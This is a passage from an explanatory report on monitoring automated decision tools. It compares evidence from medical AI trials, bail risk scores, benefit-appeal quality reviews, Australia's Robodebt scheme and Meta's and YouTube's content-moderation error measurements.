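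After statistical adjustment, the estimate reversed, with the odds of failure 23% lower in the AI group (95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). Failures were too rare for the trial to detect a small benefit. With about 4,700 patients in each group, it had a good chance of detecting a fall from 2% to about 1.25%, but it could easily have missed a fall to 1.75%. Many primary care patients also recover whatever the clinician decides, so better decisions may not change this outcome much.

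The heart-defect case and the trial result are compatible. The tool may have changed one child's life while making too little difference to the average patient for the trial to measure. A manager who heard only about such successes, or only about bad alerts, would misjudge the tool's benefit. The trial tested the tool as a second check on clinicians, so it can't show whether monitoring made the tool safer.

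### What regulators expect

US and British regulators place most of the formal duty to monitor medical AI on manufacturers. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA can approve specified changes to an AI device in advance if the company explains how it will test them. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency asks companies to consider how they will monitor a device's performance in use, and in September 2025 it invited comments on how to measure that performance. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review from October 2026, still describes monitoring in use as a growing emphasis in FDA policy. None of these documents sets a target failure rate for hospitals or a number of outputs for them to read. A tool that only drafts messages might not count as a medical device.

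Incident reports are a poor substitute for failure rates. The reports in MAUDE, the FDA's collection of reports about device problems, rarely include how many times a device was used, so nobody can turn 12 reported failures into a failure rate. Access is a smaller problem, since anyone can search the published reports online. Researchers quoted in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* nevertheless include MAUDE among the non-public FDA channels that they complain clinicians can't read.

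In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group. It recommends that hospitals assign responsibility for AI, monitor its quality after launch, check for bias, report safety events confidentially and train their staff. A physician could cite the guidance when asking for time to read a monthly sample, but it is voluntary, so the hospital wouldn't have to give her any.

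Many regulators rely on checking cases one at a time. BMJ (2026) notes that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before use. It calls this a fragile assumption when clinicians are already short of time and attention. The heart-sound experiment, in which most participants failed to report that the AI was getting worse, supports that concern.

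Since June 2025, rules enforced by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) in Great Britain have required manufacturers to collect and analyse data on their medical devices in use and to report serious incidents quickly. A separate NHS safety standard requires English health services that introduce health software to appoint a clinical safety officer and keep a record of hazards, including after launch. At the hospital with the drafting model, that officer would be an obvious person to receive the monthly missed-urgency rate.

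## What courts and benefit tribunals show

Courts and benefit agencies keep a record of every decision, and many assign cases to judges almost at random. Judges who draw cases from the same pool should see similar people, so large differences in their decisions probably come from the judges themselves. Comparisons between hospital clinics are rarely as reliable, because the clinics see different patients.

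### Risk scores in brief

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person can go home until the trial. The judge may release them on a promise to return or require cash bail, a deposit they must pay to get out. Many courts give the judge a risk score that estimates how likely the person is to miss a court date or commit a new crime. Some states use similar scores at sentencing.

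The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) adds up points for a person's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new crimes, and a warning flag for violence. Each area sets its own formula for turning these into a recommendation. Most such tools are simple points systems rather than modern AI, and they predict moderately well. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of six pretrial tools whose area under the curve ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

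A judge who jails someone never learns whether that person would have come back to court. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*. The nurse has a similar problem when patients go elsewhere, but the judge's own decision is what prevents the outcome from being observed.

### Kentucky and Virginia

In 2011, Kentucky made judges consider a risk score when setting bail. Megan Stevenson (2018) studied the effects in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, using records of more than a million criminal cases. In the months after the change, the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to The Intercept (2020). By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared as judges went back to their old habits.

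Total releases rose only slightly even at first, because many people had previously paid bail and gone home. Missed court dates and new crimes before trial also increased. A judge who slowly returned to her old habits would not have noticed it at any particular hearing, but a control chart of monthly release rates could have revealed the change within a year or two. The chart would also have shown that monitoring the score alone wasn't enough, since the change was in how people used it.

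A recommendation can affect decisions separately from the score. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. One explanation is that a lenient recommendation reduces the blame a judge would face if someone she releases commits a crime, because she can point out that the official advice was to release them.

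Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response, but that neither public safety nor incarceration detectably improved. According to the abstract of a talk by Stevenson (*HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote*, Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, 2021), defendants with low scores got shorter sentences and those with high scores got longer ones, so there was no net reduction in incarceration, despite explicit instructions that the tool was meant to lower the prison population.

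Each of those sentences could look like a sensible use of the score. A judge who gives a high-risk defendant an extra year has taken the risk seriously, and the case file doesn't show whether the state's total is falling. The instructions gave a direction for the whole system but no rate that anyone had to check.

Judges also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways. They tended to be more lenient than the score with young defendants, because the score rates them as risky while judges often see them as less to blame. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that departures were also associated with longer sentences for Black defendants, which may reflect bias. A count of overrides would not distinguish between these two kinds of departure, although a legislature might welcome the first and forbid the second. According to *Judging Risk*, judges also varied a lot in their use of the score,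 and its influence declined over time, as in Kentucky.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Before-and-after comparisons can't fully separate a tool's effect from other changes. Dane County, Wisconsin, therefore tested the PSA in a randomised trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). A clerk numbered the cases as they arrived, and staff gave the judge the PSA report only if the case number was even.

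Randomisation makes it possible to compare errors despite the selective labels problem. Suppose 1,000 people are in each half of a trial:

| | Judge doesn't see the score | Judge sees the score |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail, no new arrest | 600 | 570 |
| Released without cash bail, arrested again | 150 | 130 |
| Given cash bail | 250 | 300 |

With the score, judges make 20 fewer mistaken releases but impose cash bail needlessly about 30 more times. The number of people who got cash bail needlessly is unknown in both groups, but the difference can be estimated because people were assigned to the groups at random. Each group should therefore contain about the same number of people who would have stayed out of trouble if released. Judges released 600 of these people without the score and 570 with it, so about 30 more must have received cash bail when judges had the score.

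In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) applied this reasoning to interim data from the trial and found no significant change in the judge's errors of either kind. The PSA alone would have done worse than the judge, mostly by recommending cash bail for people who didn't need it. A large language model would also have done worse than the judge.

The judge's decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge did not see the PSA and about 76% when the judge did. A manager whose dashboard tracked only the cases with the PSA would see 76% agreement and might conclude that the judge relied heavily on it. The half of cases decided without the PSA show that most of this agreement would have happened anyway.

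*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results. Decisions moved towards the recommendations. Among people with a score of 5 for new crimes, 45% were released without cash bail when the decision-maker saw the score, compared with 58% when they didn't. But 28% of all people in the PSA group committed a new offence before their case ended, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial also found no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

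Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may have sorted people by risk rather poorly in this county. Bail also seemed to change few people's behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave if released on a promise but not if they had to pay. If that share also applied to people with a score of 5, moving 13 more in every 100 to cash bail would prevent less than one offence. A more accurate score would not have helped much, because the decision it informed had little influence on the outcome.

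### The same score in Utah

A newer trial shows how much a tool's effect depends on the people who use it. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases from four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. When the judges and the PSA disagreed, the judges were harsher, whereas in Dane County the PSA was usually harsher. The Utah judges required cash bail against a release recommendation in 52.7% of all cases when they hadn't seen the score, and in 46.1% when they had. Among only the cases with a release recommendation, the figures are about 80% and 72%.

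So the same score, used with a different local formula and by different judges, led to more lenient decisions. Whether this was an improvement depends on how bad someone thinks unnecessary bail is. In the analysis, the judges with the score generally did better as the harm assigned to cash bail increased, and neither group was clearly better at other values.

*Triage Score* also points out that a risk score estimates what a person will do if released, while the judge needs to know what bail would change. Some people will stay out of trouble whether or not the judge sets bail, and some will offend either way. Bail stops some others from offending, but it leads a few to offend who otherwise wouldn't, perhaps because they lose a job while in jail. Bail can affect two people with the same risk score differently, so an overseer who checks only whether high scores predict crime could approve a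 tool that leads to useless decisions.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider research that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges, and see no sign that judges rely on them too much. But most of the good studies cover a few American tools, and judges can ignore a points score more easily than a draft ruling written by a language model.

### Which overrides help

A judge may have good reason to overrule an algorithm, since she can see things it doesn't use. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested whether such overrides improve decisions, using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

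A strict judge will have fewer rearrests among the people she releases simply because she releases fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they asked how many of the 80% with the lowest risk scores would have missed court or been arrested again. She had jailed some of those people, so their behaviour was unknown. The researchers estimated it from the defendants of other judges, who had similar cases because cases were assigned almost at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, which showed roughly how the whole group would behave.

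On average, the judges' releases led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, a 15% increase. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen whom to override at random.

The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their override rates wouldn't have distinguished them. They seemed to differ in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts such as an out-of-state address. They also overreacted to unrelated cases. A chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows that after they heard about a defendant arrested for a serious violent felony while on release, their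 release rate for other defendants fell by up to about 12 percentage points over the next few work periods. The stronger judges showed no such reaction.

Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to tell each judge which group she belongs to. The average judge had about 610 cases and released about 500 people. With a misconduct rate of 16%, chance alone could move her figure by about three percentage points in either direction, which is more than the average gap of 2.4 points. The data support conclusions about the group, and perhaps training for all of its members, but are too imprecise to classify most judges individually.

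These results can be consistent with the Wisconsin trial, where the PSA did worse than the judge, because an algorithm can rank people better than a judge and still recommend bail for too many of them. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so the algorithm could not do worse by being too strict, while Ben-Michael and colleagues judged the PSA by its actual recommendations, which were strict. The tools also differ, as the city had built its own from local data.

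### Showing judges their own returned decisions

David Daugherty, a Social Security judge in West Virginia, decided 1,284 disability claims in fiscal year 2010 and awarded benefits in all but four, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2011. He later pleaded guilty in a bribery case involving a lawyer whose clients he had approved. Awarding benefits is routine, so a reviewer who saw only one of his awards would have had little reason for suspicion. If judges awarded benefits in 60% of claims on average, the rate for a judge with that many cases would vary by chance only between about 56% and 64%.

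Most differences between judges are less dramatic and have innocent causes, but they are still large. In a 2017 report on Social Security disability hearings, the US Government Accountability Office estimated that a typical claim's chance of success could vary by as much as 46 percentage points depending on the judge.

Gerald Ray and Jeffrey Lubbers (2015) describe one response in *A Government Success Story*. Claimants who lose before a Social Security judge can ask the agency's Appeals Council to review the decision, and the council may return it to the judge. Judges used to receive these returned cases one at a time. The council began recording its reasons in a standard form (the agency had identified about 170), and the agency built a tool called *How MI Doing?* (MI stands for management information). Judges could use it to see how many of their decisions had been returned and why, compare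 themselves with their office, region and country, and open training on the errors they made most often.

A judge who has three decisions returned in a year may assume the cases were unusual. If the tool shows that all three came back because she hadn't explained why she rejected a doctor's opinion, and that this happens twice as often to her as to other judges, she has something specific to correct. But the sample is tiny, and the feedback may come many months after the decision, which is slower than people usually need to build skill.

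Ray and Lubbers credit the council's use of data with improving decisions, but Ray was a senior official there. The agency also made other changes over the same period and kept no comparison group, so nobody can say how much the tool contributed.

The tool's main figure can also mislead. Claimants appeal denials, so a judge can get fewer cases back by denying fewer claims. Suppose one judge denies 60 of 100 claims and another denies 20. If half the denied claimants in each group appeal and the council returns a fifth of those appeals, the first judge gets six cases back and the second gets two, even though their denials are equally good. Dividing returned cases by appeals removes the difference. That rate still doesn't measure mistaken awards, so the council also needs to review a random sample of awards.

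### High quality scores in a failing system

For nearly 15 years, the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over US veterans' benefits, randomly selected about 5% of its draft decisions for quality review by a team of lawyers. When the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before issuing the decision.

In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Daniel Ho, Cassandra Handan-Nader, David Ames and David Marcus (2019) used this random selection as a natural experiment, comparing reviewed and unreviewed decisions among nearly 600,000 cases. If the review worked, a smaller share of the reviewed decisions should have been appealed or reversed by a court. They found no appreciable difference, and their estimates were precise enough to make a large benefit unlikely.

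Meanwhile, the Board reported that more than 90% of its decisions were accurate, even though the court above it sent back most of the cases it heard. Those figures don't necessarily conflict. If a board decides 50,000 cases, veterans appeal 4,000 and the court sends back 70% of the appeals, the court has found fault with 2,800 decisions, or 5.6% of the total, which would fit an accuracy score of 94%. But this can't explain why the reviewed decisions fared no better in court. The reviewers were evidently not removing the errors that led the court to send cases back.

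Ho and colleagues found a likely reason in the Board's internal records. The programme had to both correct errors and produce the accuracy figure that others used to judge the Board. A reviewer who applied a tougher standard would have improved decisions but lowered the score. A hospital that grades its own drafting model has the same conflict if the graders are also responsible for the published failure rate.

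Reviewing individual cases can miss a failing system, even when the cases are scored honestly. A reviewer usually asks whether the evidence and reasons support the decision, but in a borderline disability claim they might support either result. A judge who awards 80% of such claims and another who awards 40% could both score 95%, even though a claimant's chances depend on which judge hears the case. To detect this, someone has to compare decisions across judges or have two people decide the same case.

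Food inspectors in the Seattle area tried the second method. Ho (2017), in *Does Peer Review Work?*, randomly assigned half of the local health department's inspection staff to peer review for about four months. Pairs of inspectors visited a restaurant together, recorded violations separately, then discussed their differences. They disagreed in 60% of the inspections. Weekly meetings produced training and written guidance on the most disputed rules.

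Ho then looked at more than 28,000 inspections that staff in both groups did alone. Inspectors in the peer-review group recorded 17% to 19% more violations and appeared to become more consistent with each other. They could have become too strict rather than better at inspecting, and the trial didn't show whether fewer diners fell ill. Still, peer review changed how people worked alone, which the Board's review apparently did not.

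Several differences between the two programmes could explain this. The inspectors committed themselves before hearing a colleague's view, while the Board's reviewers started from a finished draft. Disagreements between inspectors led to clearer rules for everyone instead of a memo about one case, and nobody in their programme had a published score to protect. The hospital could copy the inspectors' approach by giving its nurses a weekly version of the double grading that its physicians used to test the intent statement.

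### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how correct rulings in individual cases can fail to stop a faulty system. From 2016, the government used an automated process to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. Payments depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only a total for a longer period. When people didn't supply payslips, the system divided the total evenly across the fortnights and treated any excess over the income they had reported as undeclared.

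Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other half she earns nothing, claims benefits and truthfully reports no income. The system averages her yearly total of A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 for each. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the system calculates that she was overpaid A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she claimed, so she appears to owe A$6,500 when she owes nothing.

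The arithmetic in her file is correct, so a reviewer who checked only whether staff had followed the procedure would pass it. The procedure itself was wrong because it treated an average as proof of what happened in particular fortnights. It was a simple rule rather than AI, but it could repeat the same error very quickly.

Some people appealed, and in March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income was not a lawful basis for a debt. He made several similar rulings that year, and other tribunal members also rejected such debts. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded a case in the Federal Court. By then, the scheme had raised at least A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people, according to the judge who approved the later class-action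 settlement.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme explained in its 2023 report why the rulings had so little effect. A decision at the tribunal's first level applied only to the person who had appealed, and the tribunal did not publish it. The department could have challenged the reasoning at the next level, where decisions are public, but it didn't. It dealt with the debts under appeal and kept sending the same kind of notice to others. The department also lacked an adequate system for alerting senior officials to rulings with wider consequences. The commission recommended setting up such a system and publishing first-level decisions.

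The department therefore had the answer it needed more than two and a half years before it stopped. A single ruling can show that every decision made in the same way is wrong, so someone has to read the reasons as well as count the results. An overseer who only counted losses might have thought the scheme was doing well, because one lost appeal in thousands looks like an acceptable error rate. Such a count also misses people who never appeal. Recalculating a random sample of 200 debts from payslips would have included them.

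### The threat to judicial independence

Many judges object to statistics about their decisions. A person before a court has a right to a decision on their own evidence, by someone who isn't worrying about a monthly average. The average may also reflect bad decisions. If most judges in an office deny too many claims, a judge who decides correctly will feel pressure from the feedback to deny more.

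Managers have given judges reason to worry. In the early 1980s, the Social Security Administration singled out judges with high award rates, initially 70% or more, and reviewed their awards. In 1984, a federal court found in *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* that the focus on award rates had created "an untenable atmosphere of tension and unfairness". In 2019, France made it a crime to use judges' names from published decisions to analyse or compare how they rule.

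Evidence from elections supports part of the objection. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines bail judges who had to face voters. Just before an election, they became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, and their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct before trial hardly changed, so public scrutiny affected who went to jail without making the public noticeably safer. Private feedback may put less pressure on judges than an election does, but it carries a similar risk if it affects their careers.

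Judicial independence protects the people whose cases judges decide, but those people also have a right to a result that doesn't depend on which judge they draw. Judges can't correct habits they don't know they have. Courts have accepted some management of judges for this reason. In *Nash v. Bowen* (1989), a federal appeals court allowed Social Security to make reasonable efforts to improve its judges' quality and output, but warned that coercing them to award fewer claims would infringe their independence.

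The objection holds against targets for outcomes, such as a maximum award rate, but is much weaker against giving judges information about their errors. An agency can show a judge privately that her decisions often omit the same required step, without telling her who should win. It can keep the figures out of decisions about pay and discipline, and compare her only with judges whose cases come from the same pool. Someone should read the files when a judge's award rate is as extreme as Daugherty's, because the rate alone can't prove that a decision was wrong. The same rules would suit the override figures for the hospital's nurses.

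### Keeping some cases free of AI

Once everyone uses a tool, nobody can tell what would have happened without it. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, David Engstrom and Daniel Ho (2020) propose *prospective benchmarking*, in which a government agency has people decide a random share of cases without AI. The agency decides the rest with the tool and compares the results. A gap is a reason to investigate, and if it widens, either the tool or the way people use it has probably changed.

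Suppose an agency decides 10,000 claims a month and sets aside 5% of them as a benchmark, decided without AI. If about half of claims succeed, a comparison of the two groups' success rates over one month has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. After a year, with 6,000 benchmark cases, the margin falls to about 1.3 points. The method is therefore better at catching a slow drift than a sudden failure, and it needs far more cases to compare small groups or rare errors.

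The hospital could do the same by having nurses answer 500 randomly chosen messages a month without seeing a draft. This is a fairer comparison than switching the model off for a day, because patients may write about different things then. About 600 of the 6,000 messages in a year would be urgent. If nurses alone gave the wrong reply to 4% of those, the hospital could estimate that rate to within about 1.6 percentage points. If staff had obtained payslips for a random share of Robodebt cases before raising a debt, those cases could have exposed the fault within months.

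Dane County had such a benchmark for two and a half years. Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that the county would provide the score for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The summary of the final results, which showed no benefit, came four years later. By then the county could no longer check whether decision-makers had started to use the score differently, as those in Kentucky and Virginia had.

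Randomly withholding the tool raises a question of fairness, because chance decides which process a person gets. This is easy to defend while nobody knows which process is better. The agency should withhold the tool in fewer cases if it proves clearly safer, and stop using it if it proves harmful.

The benchmark can also become contaminated, because a judge who sees scores in most of her cases may start to assess the others the way the tool does. This would make the tool's effect look smaller than it is. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the Dane County data to examine how judges' biases can change the estimated effect. Assigning the benchmark cases to people who never use the tool would reduce this problem, but the agency could then mistake differences between the people for effects of the tool, unless it also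 rotated the people at random.

Decisions made without AI can also be wrong. Social Security's judges differed widely in their decisions before they had an algorithm, so a tool that departs from their average could be making decisions better or worse. To find out which, the agency needs experts to grade a sample of decisions made with and without the AI, without knowing which are which.

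## What content moderation programs show

Large online platforms can't have a person decide every case, as a benefits agency could with enough staff. According to Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022), Facebook removed 933 million pieces of content in 2021, or about 30 every second. It left up far more. Software makes most of these decisions, so the platforms have had to find ways to judge moderation by its rates.

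### Why appeals can't govern the system

The most important choices in content moderation come before anyone flags a post. A platform decides the level of confidence at which its software removes a post, how far to limit the spread of borderline posts, and which outside fact-checkers to trust. A successful appeal restores one post but doesn't change those choices. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022) that it is misleading to picture moderation as a court system, in which moderators apply a platform's rules to posts and users can appeal. She argues that giving users ever more rights of appeal produces "accountability theatre".

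Douek told Hendrix (2022) on *The Sunday Show* that when Facebook banned advertisements for masks early in the pandemic, its systems also took down posts by volunteers who were making them. A looser filter would have spared the volunteers but let through more advertisements, possibly for counterfeit masks. Someone has to decide which error is worse, and a ruling on one volunteer's post doesn't settle that.

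Appeals are also a skewed sample of mistakes. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, funds the semi-independent Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions. In one quarter, the Board received 20 times as many appeals from people whose own posts Meta had removed as from people who wanted someone else's post removed. People care more about their own posts, and Douek sees no reason to think that Facebook is 20 times less accurate when it takes posts down than when it leaves them up. A platform that loosened its rules until the appeals stopped would probably leave up too much.

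Douek wants platforms to publish yearly plans for enforcing their rules, and to separate the staff who enforce them from those responsible for growth and lobbying. She also proposes "aggregated claims", in which a reviewer examines all the adverse decisions made under one type of rule in a given period. This is very close to aggregate oversight. In the invented hospital, a reviewer who received a complaint about one wound would read all of that month's replies about wounds.

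Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University, disagrees with much of this in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023). She writes that scholars had described moderation as a system for two decades, and that individual decisions are essential parts of that system. She also fears that treating the matter as a choice between old and new approaches could undo protections users only recently won.

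The two positions are closer than they sound. Douek accepts that a single error can signal a wider failure, and Klonick accepts that the problems are systemic. Unlike a failure rate, an appeal can restore a person's post and force the platform to give its reasons. Appeals can also reveal a fault early if someone is counting them.

Meta failed to act on such a warning in Colombia. It keeps a bank of forbidden images, and its software automatically removes any post that matches one. The bank included a political cartoon of police officers beating a man. The Verge Today reports that 215 people appealed against the removal of their posts and 98% of them won, but the cartoon stayed in the bank until the Oversight Board took up the case. Meta corrected the same error about 210 times without fixing its cause, much as the Australian government conceded individual Robodebt appeals but kept sending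 the notices.

Counting appeals by image would have caught this quickly. If 30% of appeals normally succeed, the first five appeals about an image would all succeed by chance about once in 400 times. If 10,000 images each drew five appeals, flagging every image whose first five appeals all succeeded would raise about 24 false alarms, and a moderator could check each one in a few minutes.

In the European Union, users can also take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform. One such body is Appeals Centre Europe, whose *Transparency Report* (2025) describes its results as a future "heatmap" of the platforms' most common mistakes. Where the centre could review the content, it overturned about two-thirds of decisions on restricted goods and services and more than half of those on adult nudity. People tend to appeal when they think they will win, so these figures don't mean that most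 such decisions are wrong. The evidence is also uneven because, according to Courthouse News, YouTube supplied no original content during the reporting period and reviewers had to use links from users. YouTube replied that the centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards.

Chu (2026) argues in *The Role of Quasi Judicial Oversight* that the European model is a stronger foundation than the Oversight Board, partly because its dispute bodies need formal certification. But certification doesn't change who appeals, so a heatmap of appeals has the usual limits of a targeted sample.

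### Measuring what users see

The number of removals doesn't measure how much rule-breaking content a platform missed. To measure that, platforms estimate *prevalence*, the share of all views that go to such content. YouTube calls its version the *violative view rate*. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube samples views, sends the videos to reviewers, and calculates what share of the views went to videos that broke its rules, excluding spam.

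Sampling views instead of videos gives more weight to the videos people watch most. If one forbidden video has a million views and a thousand others have ten each, the first accounts for 99% of their combined views, but a sample of videos would almost certainly miss it.

The samples have to be large because violations are rare. By the usual formula for a margin of error, measuring a rate of 0.1% to within 0.02 percentage points takes about 96,000 randomly chosen views, of which only about 96 would be of content that breaks the rules. At 30 seconds a view, reviewers would need 800 hours. Google (2022) reported a rate of 0.10% to 0.11% for YouTube from July to September that year. If that range is a 95% interval from a simple random sample, YouTube needed at least 400,000 views, even allowing for rounding. Stratified sampling could reduce the number needed. Google also asked an outside expert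 to review its sampling, in a report from the consulting firm Analysis Group.

At rates this low, reviewers' false alarms distort the result, as the grader model's did in the hospital. If reviewers catch 80% of violations but wrongly flag one in 1,000 non-violating views, they will report a true rate of 0.1% as 0.18%.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes a rise in the measured prevalence of nudity and violent content on Facebook and Instagram largely to changes in how the company trained its reviewers and organised their work. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives the same explanation for a rise in nudity on Instagram in the next quarter, from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. The measured rate rose by about half, apparently because reviewers labelled the samples differently.

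A later improvement is hard to interpret for the same reason. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says that nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% of views between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, and credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement. But Meta had announced in March that its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence. If the company changed both its enforcement and its measurement in that period, the published figures don't show how much each contributed to the drop. Meta could check whether the new tools affected the measurement by having them grade an old sample with settled labels.

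Changing a platform's rules also changes its violative view rate. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* notes that stricter rules on online gambling slightly increased the rate in early 2025. The platform had changed its intent statement, so some previously acceptable videos became violations.

Prevalence also counts every view equally. A threat that 20 people see in a private group adds 20 views, while a nude photograph that a million people see adds a million. A platform could therefore reduce overall prevalence while threats became more common. It needs a separate measure for each kind of harm, and targeted searches for some rare harms.

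### A wrongful removal and a request for an audit

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted a picture to raise awareness of breast cancer. Five of its eight photographs of symptoms showed uncovered nipples. An automated system removed the post under the rules on nudity, although those rules allow nudity for breast cancer awareness. Facebook, as Meta was then called, restored the post after the Oversight Board selected the case, according to the board's *Case decision 2020-004-IG-UA*.

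The Board still issued a ruling in January 2021. Although the case concerned one post, the Board recommended an internal audit to measure the whole system. The audit would continuously examine a representative sample of automated removals so that the company could reverse its mistakes and learn from them.

Meta's *Breast Cancer Symptoms and Nudity* (2023) responds to six recommendations but not to the request for an audit. The company committed to improving its detection of images showing breast cancer symptoms. It explained that it couldn't exempt every post that mentions breast cancer, because some people add those words to get forbidden images past the software. It added that posts about breast cancer are rare compared with other nudity, so the software has fewer examples to learn from. Both explanations are reasonable, and they are also good reasons to keep measuring the errors.

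Four years later, Meta was still making the same error. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) concerns 15 posts from October and November 2024 that Meta wrongly removed and restored only after the Board raised them. The Board considers that Meta never addressed the audit recommendation, because the company merged it with the detection recommendation without discussing the procedure. As evidence of progress, Meta said that its improvements had sent an extra 1,000 posts to human reviewers over four weeks in 2023 instead of removing them automatically.

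Neither number shows how often the system still fails. The 15 wrongful removals could come from 20 breast cancer posts or 20,000, and nobody knows how many legitimate posts the software removed during the four weeks when it spared 1,000. An ordinary random sample might not have answered the question either. If one nudity removal in 1,000 concerns breast cancer, a sample of 10,000 removals would contain only about ten such posts. Meta would need to sample health posts separately.

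Another case led to an audit. In 2021, Facebook removed a user's post that was nearly identical to one from the news network Al Jazeera. The Board recommended that an independent body examine whether Facebook moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias, as the Dangerous Speech Project's *Content Moderation Needs Auditing at Scale, Starting with Israel and Palestine* describes. Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR, which reported in 2022 that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. One reason, which nobody could have discovered by reviewing a single Arabic post, was that the company had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew.

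The Board has since paid more attention to whole systems. Its 2024 paper, *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, warns that automation can amplify human error and leaves little time for people to intervene. In the second half of 2025, the Board agreed to advise on expanding Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts, and, for the first time, to review how Meta disables accounts. *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* lists reforms to Meta's systems among the Board's successes but criticises the Board's approach as formalistic.

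Meta reports that by the end of 2025 it had committed to implementing, or exploring the feasibility of implementing, 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered. That figure combines both kinds of commitment. The audit request shows why the Board also needs to track what happened to each recommendation.

### How many removals are mistakes

In January 2025, Meta said that it had removed millions of pieces of content a day the previous month, and that one or two out of every ten of those removals might have been mistakes. The company used this estimate to justify removing less content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeats the estimate and adds that the figure excluded action against large spam attacks. Meta didn't publish a sample size, margin of error or method with the estimate, so outsiders can't judge how reliable it was.

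Meta said it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. It had switched off some automated systems that made too many errors and raised the confidence level others needed before removing a post. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* points out that Meta didn't explain how it calculated the reduction. A platform can halve its mistakes by removing half as much, without becoming more accurate. Over the same months, the prevalence of violent content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Meta attributed the increase partly to its work on reducing mistakes.

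Meta did not describe a proper measurement until December 2025. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers label samples of removed content and the company calculates what share actually broke the rules. Two people may label the same item, with a third to settle disagreements. This resembles the audit the Board requested almost five years earlier, though Meta doesn't present it as a response to the Board. The published averages don't show how well the software handles breast cancer posts.

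In Meta's first results, precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. In the first half of 2026, it averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These results are broadly consistent with the earlier estimate of one or two mistakes in ten, but they don't confirm it, because Meta hasn't said whether it used the same method or excluded the same spam removals.

The same moderation results can sound very different depending on what the mistakes are divided by. Meta emphasised that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. As a share of removals, the mistakes came to about one in ten. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* gives the counts as at least 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, more than 50 million in total.

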